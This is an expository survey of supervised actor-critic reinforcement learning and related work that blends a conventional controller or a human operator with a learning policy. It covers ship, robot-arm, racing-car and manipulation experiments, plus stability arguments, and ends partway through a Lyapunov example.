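Rosenstein and Barto tried the supervised actor-critic on a simulated ship, a simulated robot arm and a real one. In all three tasks, the supervisor is a simple controller that wastes time or effort but always reaches the goal, so the learner succeeds from the first trial. The experiments measure how much the learner improves on the controller and how much time or effort the practice takes.

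### Steering the ship

The ship moves through the water at a constant speed of C = 0.01 kilometres per second. If its position in kilometres is (x, y) and its heading is φ, its velocity is

horizontal: C·(cos φ − y)

vertical: C·sin φ.

The term −y represents the current, which flows horizontally. The current changes direction at the line y = 0 and grows stronger with distance from it. The goal is a circle with a radius of 100 metres around (0, 0). The ship starts at (3.66, −1.86).

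Under the supervisor, the ship at first drifts away from the goal. By the second decision, 25 seconds into the voyage, it is about 230 metres further right and 110 metres higher. As it climbs, it reaches slower water and can make progress towards the goal. The voyage takes 1,111 seconds, or about 45 decisions. The optimal route takes 536.6 seconds, so a perfect learner could save 52 per cent of the time.

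Rosenstein ran the supervised actor-critic 10 times for 2,500 trials each, with an actor that initially steered left everywhere. Voyage times fell quickly over the first 100 trials and then approached the optimum more slowly.

### Sharing control or imitating first

For comparison, Rosenstein pre-trained the actor and the critic for 500 or 1,000 trials while the supervisor steered. The actor then took over completely and learned from reward alone. Pre-training by imitation looked much better than sharing control with the supervisor, judged by voyage times after the actor took over.

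The ranking reverses if the practice voyages count too. While the supervisor steers, the actor's learning does not shorten the voyages, so each one from the usual starting point still takes 1,111 seconds. Rosenstein measured the voyage time after every 100 trials and added up the results. By this total, shared control was still ahead after 2,500 trials, and the version with 500 imitation trials overtook it only after 3,200.

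A designer who can train the learner in simulation can ignore the cumulative total and have the learner imitate the supervisor first. On a working ship, every practice voyage uses fuel and time, so these results favour shared control if the ship will make fewer than about 3,200 voyages.

Imitating first also fails if the pre-training is too short. After 300 or 400 trials of imitation, the actor reached the goal unreliably, and after 100 or 200 it never did. Under shared control, the actor has full autonomy along a regular route after about 51 trials. It probably needs so little supervision because the supervisor takes over again when the ship strays.

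The comparison is not quite fair, because Rosenstein started the imitation voyages at random points in a 6 by 4 kilometre area but always started the shared-control ship at the same place. The imitating actor therefore trained over a much larger area but had less practice on the route that mattered, which may partly explain why it needed so many trials. Random starts might also have changed the results for shared control.

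### Saving effort with a simulated arm

The simulated arm had two links, each half a metre long and weighing 2.5 kilograms. It had to turn its first joint from −90 to 135 degrees and its second from 0 to 90, with as little effort as possible. The supervisor and the actor each proposed joint speeds every 0.75 seconds, so a movement at top speed took only about 11 decisions.

A conventional low-level controller turned these speeds into motor torques a thousand times per second. It limited the acceleration, calculated where each joint should be a millisecond later and pushed the joint towards that position. It also added the torque needed to offset gravity. If speed commands stopped arriving, the arm would come safely to rest.

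This arrangement simplifies learning because the actor can choose speeds from the joint positions alone, without tracking how fast the joints are already moving. The low-level controller compensates for the forces that the actor is supposed to exploit, so Rosenstein and Barto made the reward depend on them by setting it to the negative of the effort used in each interval. A path that worked with gravity therefore received a higher reward than one that worked against it.

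After 5,000 trials, the two example runs used about 12 per cent less effort than the supervisor's 258 newton-metre-seconds. The best solution observed used 16 per cent less, and the true optimum is unknown.

Most of the improvement in average performance over 25 runs came within the first 400 trials. At the supervisor's speed, those trials take about 52 minutes of movement, compared with eleven hours for the full experiment. The remaining trials mainly reduced variability as the exploration noise faded.

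### The real arm

Rosenstein and Barto then repeated the task on a seven-joint robot arm, the WAM made by Barrett Technology. They raised the speed limit to 0.75 radians per second and kept the noise at a constant 0.25 radians per second. They did five runs of 120 trials. Each run involved about eight and a half minutes of movement, not counting the returns to the starting position.

By the end, the arm used about 20 per cent less effort than under the supervisor alone, and the improvement was already statistically significant after 60 trials. The average movement took slightly longer, 4.34 seconds instead of 4.16. Because effort adds up over time, the average torque must have fallen by about 23 per cent.

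For the first 10 to 20 trials, the arm did worse than under the supervisor alone because k rose by 0.10 per trial, giving the actor control faster than it learned to move.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the arm visits a state once per trial, the supervisor always commands 0.75 radians per second there, and the actor stores a single speed for it. Without noise or learning from reward, the actor closes a fraction 0.1·(1 − k) of the gap on each visit:

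| Trial | k | Actor's speed | Arm's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When supervision ends, the actor has reached only 43 per cent of the supervisor's speed. With the simulated arm's smaller increment of 0.02, it would have reached 93 per cent.

The real actor probably copied faster than this, because each correction also changes its output in neighbouring states, and a slow arm makes more decisions in each region. But the calculation shows why a handover that worked in simulation could fail at five times the speed. With the smaller increment, the handover alone would have taken about 50 of the 120 trials.

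### Comparisons that are missing

Rosenstein and Barto did not plot any runs without a supervisor for these tasks, although they call the tasks "virtually impossible" to solve with reinforcement learning alone. The closest evidence is that the ship never reached the goal after 100 or 200 trials of imitation, and an actor with no imitation at all would hardly have done better.

They didn't test the older update rule either, so only argument supports their preference for the newer one. They also didn't separate the effects of the supervisor's two roles, steering and teaching. A run in which the supervisor shared control but the actor learned only from reward would have shown how much the copying contributed. In the arm experiments, they didn't compare their method with doing imitation first, the one alternative they had tried on the ship.

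### Learners with and without a controller

A more recent ship experiment includes the missing run without a supervisor. In *Harnessing traditional controllers for fast-track training of deep reinforcement learning control strategies*, Alam and Carlucho (2024) simulated a container ship that had to steer to a randomly placed destination using its rudder. The learner was DDPG, an actor-critic method with neural networks. The learner earned 100 points on arrival and nothing otherwise.

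A conventional feedback controller steered for the first 2,000 of 5,000 episodes, and the learner trained on a record of those voyages. When the learner took over, it had trouble reaching the destination at first, but eventually reached it in every episode. Without the controller's voyages, the same learner never reached the destination, so every reward was zero and it had nothing to learn from.

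The trained learner also followed test paths slightly more accurately than the controller. On a figure-of-eight course, its typical distance from the path was 0.355 ship lengths, against 0.419 for the controller, a reduction of 15 per cent. The reduction was 3 per cent on an elliptical course and less than 1 per cent on a heart-shaped one. Alam and Carlucho used a single random seed, so these small differences could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the contrast between always arriving and never arriving, though that contrast applies to a reward that provides no information until the ship reaches its destination.

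Cheng and colleagues compared their mixture of a controller and a learner with plain DDPG on three tasks, repeating each test five or six times. In pole balancing, they designed the controller from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60 per cent. The controller could still keep the pole up, and the reward measured how steadily it did so. The car-following task used recordings of five cars on an 8-mile stretch of public road, with the program controlling the fourth car. The controller stayed well away from the cars in front and behind by accelerating or braking hard, which wasted fuel. In the racing simulator, a simple controller could complete a lap, but slowly.

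With a suitable weight, the mixture did better than both the controller and plain DDPG on all three tasks, and its results varied less between runs than plain DDPG's. This supports the claim that a mediocre controller can help a learner that struggles alone. The experiments don't show whether the learner can later do without the controller, which remained part of the final policy.

Keeping the controller also let Cheng and colleagues prove a stability result. If the controller is robust enough, and there are limits on how far the learner can depart from it and on the model's errors, the system moves into a region around its target and stays there. In the pole-balancing runs, the largest deviations from the target shrank as the controller's share grew, as the theory predicts. The system could still hit an obstacle inside that region.

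### Withdrawing the controller

*Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (Zhang, Balkcom and Li, 2019) studied what happens to a blended policy as the supervisor withdraws. The learner weights reward and imitation by the learner's and supervisor's shares of control, much as Rosenstein's does. The main task was landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The supervisor was a DDPG learner already trained for 1,500 episodes, and its share of control fell by 6 per cent every four episodes.

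When this share dropped below 47 per cent, the score fell sharply and recovered only with further training. This probably happened because the actor had learned to compensate for its supervisor. In the earlier single-decision example, an actor that has half the control and learns only from reward steers 130 degrees to make the ship steer 90. If the supervisor's share falls to 47 per cent and the actor doesn't adjust, the ship steers 92.4 degrees. Further reductions increase the error if they come faster than the actor can adapt.

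Zhang, Balkcom and Li solve this by adding a second network, the *pioneer*, to prepare for the next reduction. It learns the action that would reproduce the present behaviour when blended with the supervisor's action at the new weights. In the example, that action is a heading of 125.5 degrees. When the supervisor's share falls, the pioneer replaces the actor. With the pioneer, the average score stayed above 200, the level of a successful landing, throughout the supervisor's withdrawal.

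A weaker supervisor also helped, but less. Over 300 episodes, the supervisor alone crashed 54 times and the combined policy crashed 23 times, but successful landings rose only from 30 to 37. On a pendulum task, a supervisor that scored about 255 out of a possible 1,000 improved performance only slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor supervisor spends much of its time in states that matter little for the task. Plain DDPG did not land successfully in its first 340 episodes, but this comparison excludes the 1,000 or more episodes needed to train each supervisor, which a hand-written controller would not require.

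A supervisor can also withdraw only partially. *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (Badoual and Moura, 2021) used the supervised actor-critic to trade electricity from a large simulated battery. The supervisor was a *predictive controller*. At each step, it plans a whole day's purchases and sales from price forecasts, carries out the first step of that plan and then plans again. It ignores the effect of the battery's own bids on the price.

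For the first 400 steps, the controller bid alone. The learner's share of the bid then rose to one half and stayed there. Over five months of Australian demand data, the blended policy earned an average of 599 dollars a day, 3.4 times the controller's 175. The controller offered to sell at exactly its forecast price, which often made it the last seller the market needed, so the market bought only part of what it offered. Overall, the market accepted 15 per cent of the capacity the controller bid and 80 per cent of what the blended policy bid.

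The result shows how much a learner can gain when the supervisor's model omits something important. But Badoual and Moura had to make the battery unrealistically large to give it that much influence on prices, and the actor never traded alone. The supervisor's bids always respected the battery's limits, but 6 per cent of the blended bids, in which the supervisor and the actor had equal shares, would have broken them. A safety filter, which they call a *shield*, replaced those bids with the supervisor's.

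### Overriding only when necessary

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a real racing car, one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car, without practice in simulation. The learner steered while the car moved at a constant 2 metres per second. A supervisor checked each command and replaced it only if it would lead to an unsafe state. This amounts to switching k between 1 and 0, although the actor didn't copy the supervisor's action.

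To find the safe states, the program first lists every combination of a position on the track and one of 41 orientations of the car. It then removes any state from which none of nine steering angles leads to another state on the list. This may leave other states without a safe successor, so the program repeats the step until no more states can be removed. From every remaining state, the car can keep driving without hitting the boundary if the map and the model of the car's motion are accurate. When the supervisor has to step in, it steers towards the centre of the track.

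The learner's only reward was a penalty of 1 for each intervention. At first, the supervisor replaced most of the learner's commands, but after 300 to 400 decisions it rarely had to. Training took two laps, or about 800 decisions, and the car never crashed. The two laps lasted around 10 minutes because the car stopped after every 20 decisions to update its network.

Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the learner with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. On the training track, the learner trained on the real car completed a lap in 32.5 seconds, and the one trained in simulation took 35.5. On a second, smaller track, their times were 10.1 and 12.8 seconds. The learner trained on the real car also steered more smoothly on both tracks.

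This is some of the clearest evidence that an actor can learn quickly on a real machine and then perform well alone. It doesn't show that real-world training caused the advantage, because the two learners also had different rewards. The simulation-trained learner earned points for progress and lost them for crashing, but it wasn't penalized for swerving close to the boundary. The intervention penalty also helped in simulation. On one of four simulated tracks, learners trained with the supervisor finished 95 per cent of their test laps, compared with 70 per cent for learners trained without it.

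### Learning corrections to a fixed policy

Most of the strongest recent results on real robots come from residual learning, in which the learner adds a correction to the actions of an existing policy. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the method from early work on conventional feedback controllers to policies that imitate human demonstrations. Designers usually *freeze* such a policy, keeping its parameters fixed while the correction is learned.

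In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this method on a wheeled humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The robot first collects experience by adding random noise to the frozen policy's actions. The critic then learns the value of the complete action, and a small network learns which correction would increase that value. This network receives the frozen policy's action along with the camera images and joint positions, so it can respond to what the robot is about to do. Half of each training batch comes from the original human demonstrations. The robot receives a reward only for completing the task.

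Three papers used different robots and training methods. *CANDO* (2026) trained corrections on a two-armed robot for four tasks. *SmoothRL* (2026) trained them for tossing an object, capping a pen and opening a box. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) describes corrections for a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The success rates below can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ.

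| Work | Task | Frozen policy alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | First humanoid task | 14% | 64% |
| Ankile and colleagues | Second humanoid task | 23% | 64% |
| *CANDO* | Average of four tasks | 40% | 87.5% |
| *SmoothRL* | Opening a box | 30% | 90% |
| *Object-Centric Residual RL* | Average of five tasks | 42% | 76% |

The robots practiced little by the standards of reinforcement learning. The humanoid needed 134 attempts for the first task and 343 for the second, and the box-opening robot had 250. A robot that fails most of the time can evidently still provide a useful starting point, as long as it sometimes succeeds or comes close.

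The choice of learning method also matters. In the *CANDO* experiment, the DICE method raised the average success rate only from 40 to 42.5 per cent, and DSRL raised it to 55 per cent. A simpler version of CANDO reached 86.25 per cent, one success fewer than the full version in 80 test trials. The objects were always in the same positions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections would still work with the objects elsewhere.

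A correction can also reduce a robot's performance before improving it. In the box-opening task, the success rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent after 150 attempts, then rose to 40 and finally to 90. Starting with a correction near zero avoids the early slowdown of Rosenstein and Barto's real arm, but the correction can still worsen performance once it grows, and a frozen policy does not check whether the correction is harmful.

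The vision-language-action model avoided this risk on the real robot because its correction was trained entirely in simulation. To prepare it for imperfect cameras, the training program added noise to the objects' estimated positions and sometimes withheld them. The correction worked on the real robot without further training. Simulation can therefore still be a practical place to explore, even though Evans and colleagues found an advantage in training on the real car.

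## Experiments with a human as supervisor

Rosenstein and Barto also tried the supervised actor-critic with a person as supervisor. In a 2002 simulation, someone used a mouse to steer a robot arm that had to put a peg into a slot. The aim was to make the method useful for *telerobotics*, the remote operation of robots. In the abstract of a talk, *Supervised Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Rosenstein gave NASA's Robonaut as an example of a remotely operated robot.

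Operating a remote robot is tiring. The operator sets its goals, manages the sub-tasks, decides how to grasp each tool and guides the fine movements with limited and sometimes confusing feedback. Rosenstein and Barto hoped a learner could take over the details, especially those that depend on touch and are hard to convey through an interface, while the person stayed in charge of the goals.

### Choosing the slot

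At first the actor has learned nothing about the task, so the operator steers the whole movement. After 5 to 10 trials, the actor has learned enough to generate movements of its own. Short bars on the screen show where the gripper would go next if the actor had control. The program calculates these positions from a model of how the arm moves, so the operator can see a mistake before the arm makes it.

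In Rosenstein and Barto's example after 20 trials, the peg belongs in the upper slot, but the bars point towards the middle one. The state the actor receives does not include which slot is the target. The person briefly pushes the arm towards the upper slot, then lets go, and the actor completes the movement.

Rosenstein and Barto don't explain why the actor chose the middle slot, but their update rule suggests a reason. An actor that reduces its squared supervisory error learns the average of the commands it has received in each state. If the upper slot lies 30 degrees above straight ahead, the lower one lies 30 degrees below, and the person has aimed at all three slots equally often, the average command from the starting position is straight ahead, towards the middle slot. Near the upper slot, however, almost all earlier commands led into that slot, so the average does too. A short push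 is therefore enough to bring the arm to where the actor has learned to move into the desired slot.

They considered full autonomy undesirable for this task because an actor working alone would have to guess the slot. A person who stays in control can choose the slot and still rest during the short stretches that the actor handles. The example illustrates this idea without testing it, since they reported no success rates, completion times or measurements of the operator's workload. The simulation also had perfect sensors and motors and a simplified model of contact between peg and slot.

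### How a person differs from a controller

Unlike a feedback controller, which proposes an action at every step, a person proposes one only while moving the mouse. Without a command there is no supervisory error to learn from, so the program has to rely on reward, as it does at k = 1. The person's corrections also come mostly in states where the actor was about to fail. This saves the person from demonstrating what the actor can already do, but it can mislead the critic. If the operator always steps in just before the robot drops a part, the critic learns that the states before the intervention usually lead to success.

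A different problem arises because the actor's state does not include the target slot. If the person overrides the actor with a higher command, the update raises the actor's direction, although the next peg may belong in the lower slot. The correction was right for that trial, but it cannot be distinguished from noise using the actor's state alone. More practice cannot remove this error unless the designer adds the target to the state.

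People also react slowly. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, estimated that a person needed about 0.8 seconds to judge one moment of a video game. A robot that receives 50 commands per second carries out 40 of them in that time. The program therefore records the correction in a later state than the one that prompted it, and the actor's original mistake may go uncorrected. Remote operation adds the time the signal takes to travel.

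Unlike a feedback controller, a person does not always give the same command in the same state. Suppose a person's corrections in one state vary around a good heading with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. With a step size of 0.1, the actor's heading would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 2.3 degrees, even under full supervision. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this inconsistency on a real robot arm with seven joints. The spread of the human corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one.

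Fatigue can make this worse during a session. A tired operator may correct late, carelessly or not at all, so later data are less reliable than earlier data. The number of corrections then falls even if the actor has not improved.

The interface itself also affects the data. If the supervisor can move only one of two joints at a time with a mouse, the command for the other joint is zero. The update rule uses that zero as an example and trains the joint to stand still, which adds to the coordination problem Rosenstein and Barto warned of. In one of Zhao and colleagues' two-armed tasks, the operator corrected only the right arm, and the program let the learner change only that arm's movements.

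### Blocking actions in video games

Saunders and colleagues gave the human a narrower job. A person watched a reinforcement learner play an Atari game and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. The game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty. In terms of the autonomy parameter k, k was 1 at most steps and 0 when the person stepped in. Unlike Rosenstein's actor, the learner did not copy the replacement action.

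The person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to reproduce the person's decisions. They set a low threshold for blocking actions, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The blocker then replaced the person and supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game back at normal speed.

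| Game | Outcome to prevent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

The learners still became good at Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the blocker was less reliable in situations that differed from its training examples. Human mistakes also affected the results. Retraining the blocker after 20 minutes spent correcting errors in the roughly 20,000 recorded decisions cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

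For comparison, other learners received the penalty but could still carry out the action, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the learner rarely encountered the forbidden zone once it had learned to avoid it, and it gradually forgot to do so as training continued on other situations. It attempted forbidden actions 12 times per thousand episodes while training continued, and 3 times per thousand with training switched off. Jensen and colleagues had given a similar reason for returning some control to the supervisor in states that the learner no longer visits.

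Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per judgement × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The figure was low because the untrained learner often headed for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate was at least a year. A person who supervises an actor-critic faces the same difficulty, since they must watch longer for each further correction as the actor improves.

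### Taking over a real robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms with HIL-SERL, a system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves the gripper in three dimensions. The robot earns a reward only when an image classifier classifies the task as complete.

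The operator's action completely replaces the actor's, as at k = 0, but the actor does not have to imitate it. This separates control from teaching, as Rosenstein and Barto had sought to do. The critic estimates the value of each action, Q(s, a), so it can learn from any recorded action, whoever chose it. The actor then shifts towards actions with high estimated values. Corrections go into two datasets, one for human actions and one for everything that happens during practice. Each training batch takes half its examples from each dataset, so the human examples are used often.

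HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, which included fitting a memory card, clipping a cable and attaching part of a car dashboard. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and 6 hours for the other, threading a timing belt. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average, although for most tasks they learned from the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. They took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

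The operators took over often and for long stretches at first, then made shorter corrections, and the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero. This decline is weak evidence of learning by itself, because the operator decides when to intervene, so the tests without an operator are more convincing.

Live corrections clearly helped. When Luo, Xu and colleagues trained the system with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard. But they warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this inflates the critic's estimates and can make training unstable. They also could not use corrections when the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, so they supplied 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

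### How closely to follow a correction

Rosenstein's update rule pulls the actor towards every correction, however good the actor already is. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a lasting pull of this kind on a robot that had to fit the two branches of a cable into separate slots. One version of the learner was penalised for departing from a policy trained on human examples, and the penalty had the same weight as the reward objective. After about 70 minutes, this version succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and still needed the operator for 11.3 per cent of the steps. Without the penalty, the learner succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and needed no help.

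They trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference is consistent with the earlier calculation for a single decision, in which an actor under a constant supervised pull can settle short of the best heading.

ReF-HIL uses the human examples to mark out a region of sensible actions. The actor follows the critic alone within this region, and a penalty pushes it back if it leaves. The successful human examples also set a minimum for the critic's estimates, so that the critic does not undervalue an approach known to work. When the operator intervenes, the program lowers the ratings of up to ten of the robot's preceding actions. At ten commands per second, these cover the last second before the takeover, which helps account for the operator's delay in intervening.

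*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a gentler form of imitation called SiLRI. It learns how much the operator's actions vary in each state and lets the actor deviate further from them where they vary more. For example, if the limit on deviation equals the spread of the operator's actions, the actor may deviate by 2 degrees where the operator is consistent and by 10 where the operator is not. Each state has its own imitation weight, which rises when the actor exceeds the limit and falls when the actor is within it. The weight resembles a k that varies by state, but it depends on the operator's consistency instead of the number of visits, and it affects learning but not control of the robot.

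Luo, Wang and colleagues compared four methods on a robot arm, each starting from the same 20 demonstrations. HG-DAgger learns only by imitating demonstrations and corrections. The table gives success rates over 60 trials without an operator.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 100 |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 100 |
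| Fitting a gear | 38.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 95.0 |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Routing a cable | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |

ReF-HIL first reached 90 per cent after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, depending on the task. HIL-SERL did poorly here, despite perfect scores in its original experiments. Those experiments used different tasks and a different robot, and HIL-SERL needed at least an hour on every task. Luo, Wang and colleagues also adapted the software themselves. The comparison therefore suggests that ReF-HIL learns quickly on this equipment, but doesn't show that HIL-SERL fails in general. It also suggests that success with human corrections depends heavily on the details of the system.

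Restricting the learner to a region around the human examples does not always help. On the gear task, removing this restriction raised ReF-HIL's success rate from 95 to 100 per cent. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from the restriction, especially when the human corrections are inconsistent.

### Corrections to robot foundation models

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model trained on large collections of human demonstrations. Two recent methods keep this model frozen and train a small actor-critic to refine its proposed actions, so the learner has two supervisors, the model and a person.

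*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trains the actor to maximise the critic's estimate minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the actor's action and a reference action. The reference is normally the action proposed by the frozen model. When the operator takes over, the robot executes the human's action, which also becomes the reference. The penalty then pulls the actor in the direction aS − aA, as Rosenstein's supervised term does. The penalty's weight stays fixed, whereas the weight on Rosenstein's term, 1 − k, falls as the actor gains autonomy.

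The operator also decides when the frozen model should hand over to the learner, usually for the 5 to 20 seconds that require the most precision. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the learner raised success at driving in a screw from 20 to 65 per cent and made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. Half of its attempts to plug in a network cable were faster than every human demonstration. It had learned to press and wiggle the connector, which none of the demonstrations showed. HIL-SERL failed to learn this task from the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HIL-SERL choosing one small movement at a time, which means the reward at the end has to spread back over hundreds of decisions. Their learner chooses ten movements at once.

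Zhao and colleagues found a weakness in replacing the reference with the human action. The actor then sometimes receives a human action as input during training, but always receives the model's proposal when it works alone. Their method, BEE, stores both the proposal and the human action. A separate network learns to predict how a person would change each proposal and how much that change would vary for each joint. The program divides the actor's distance from the predicted correction by this expected spread and squares the result. A departure of 3 degrees therefore counts nine times as much on a joint with a spread of 1 degree as on one with a spread of 3 degrees.

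BEE and the RL Token method used the same amount of robot data in the tests. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the operator's share of the steps over all of BEE's training.

| Task | Frozen model | RL Token | BEE | Human control with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90 | 58.3 | 100 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0 | 21.7 | 85 | 17.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 73.3 | 90 | 65.3 |
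| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3 | 76.7 | 90 | 27.4 |

The RL Token method reached 96.7 per cent on the charger with three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there was in large part faster learning. A person may still have to do a lot of the work. On the cloth task, the operator controlled the robot for almost two thirds of the practice, as the last column shows. The success rates for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, most delicate phase of each task.

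Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, retrained the whole foundation model instead of adding a small learner. A critic estimates how many steps remain until success, and the program labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative" according to whether it brought the robot sufficiently closer to it. The model learns to produce either kind of action when given its label, and when it controls the robot it always receives the positive label.

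Human corrections count as positive regardless of the critic's estimate. They therefore affect training much as they do under Rosenstein's rule, with the same weakness when the supervisor is wrong. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops.

In a box-assembly task, each of two rounds of training added 600 attempts by the robot without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. The robot folded and labelled about 90 per cent of the boxes within the time limit. Robots trained with this method also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

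Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. A person who takes over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts do not correct it consistently or improve finer qualities such as its speed. They used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts, the robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time and folded 50 per cent more clothes per hour.

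## The safety argument for a composite policy under human watch

Rosenstein and Barto did not set out a formal safety argument for their method, but their texts contain the pieces of one. In 2004, Rosenstein and Barto wrote that the supervisor "protects the learning system from risky behavior" and may override bad commands to guarantee a minimum standard of performance. Rosenstein also allowed for a person who adjusts k while a feedback controller supervises. Together these remarks suggest the following argument:

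1. The supervisor alone reaches the goal without unacceptable harm.
2. The blend of supervisor and actor does the same while k is low.
3. k rises only where the actor has become competent.
4. A person who watches can lower k in time if something goes wrong.

If all four premises hold, performance stays acceptable throughout learning. Rosenstein and Barto claimed less than this. They measured time and effort, not harm, and wrote that slow learning might be tolerable if a robot came with provable guarantees on its worst performance, which they did not think they had yet.

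The premise about the supervisor is the easiest to check, because a designer can test a controller before any learning starts. But the test covers only the controller's region of attraction. A controller that always points the ship at the goal gets it there safely only if no rock lies in the way. The actor may also take the ship to places where nobody has tested the supervisor, and an override there may not help.

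### Two good controllers with a bad average

As the earlier rock example showed, averaging two safe headings can lead to a collision. Blending can also fail when there are no obstacles, because the average of two stable controllers may be unstable.

Suppose two numbers, x and y, measure a machine's distance from its target, and the controller sets both for the next step. The supervisor sets the new x to 3y and the new y to 0, so the machine moves from (1, 1) to (3, 0) and reaches the target, (0, 0), in two steps. The actor sets the new x to 0 and the new y to 3x, and also reaches the target in two steps. At k = 0.5, the blend sets the new x to 1.5y and the new y to 1.5x. The machine then moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) to (2.25, 2.25), and both errors grow by half at every step.

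The errors grow for every k between about 0.13 and 0.87, so a gradual handover from this supervisor to this actor would fail for most of the transition, even though both are competent. A k below 0.13 is safe here, but the designer must know both controllers to calculate that limit, and a real actor keeps changing. This helps explain the constraints on exploration and on the transfer of control that Rosenstein thought a stability proof would need.

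### The actor as a disturbance

Cheng and colleagues provide such constraints. They treat the actor as a disturbance to the controller, like a gust of wind, but one that tends to improve performance.

The designer begins with a simplified model of the machine:

rate of change of s = A·s + B·a + d.

Here s is the deviation from the target, a is the action, A and B are matrices taken from the model, and d is the disturbance, meaning everything the model leaves out. H-infinity control, a standard method, produces a controller that limits the effect of the worst possible disturbance. Cheng and colleagues assume that such a controller exists and stabilises the machine within some region.

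The blended action is aS + k·(aE − aS), so an actor that stays within a limit Cπ of the controller disturbs the controller's action by at most k·Cπ. The designer also needs a limit CD on the size of d.

The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum that comes to rest at its lowest point. If this quantity falls whenever the machine is outside a certain region, the machine must enter the region and stay there. Cheng and colleagues show that it falls whenever the distance from the target is greater than

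(2‖P‖·CD + 2k·‖PB‖·Cπ) / m.

The matrix P defines the Lyapunov function, the double bars denote the size of a matrix, and m is larger for a more robust controller.

Suppose that for some robot the model's errors contribute 20 centimetres to this distance and an actor in full control would contribute another 100. The robot stays within 20 + 100k centimetres of its target, which is 45 centimetres at k = 0.25 and 120 at k = 1. If the controller stabilises the robot only within 70 centimetres of the target, the guarantee holds only up to k = 0.5. The proof applies to each state separately, so k may vary as long as it stays below the value used in the formula.

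The theorem lets a designer calculate whether blending is safe at low k, given a model, a limit on the model's errors and a hard limit on the actor. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, but Rosenstein and Barto's simulated arm had clipped speeds, so its actor and supervisor could differ by at most 1 radian per second on each joint. The theorem covers full autonomy only if the actor never departs from the controller by more than Cπ, which may exclude the best solution.

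### Allowing only actions that make progress

Rosenstein and Barto cited *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), by Theodore Perkins and Barto, as early progress towards provable guarantees. Perkins and Barto restrict the learner to actions that lower a Lyapunov function. The learner may still choose a poor action, but every choice brings it closer to the goal.

A falling pole gives a simple illustration, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. Suppose the deviation from vertical doubles at every step and the controller can then add or subtract up to 1:

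new deviation = 2 × deviation + action.

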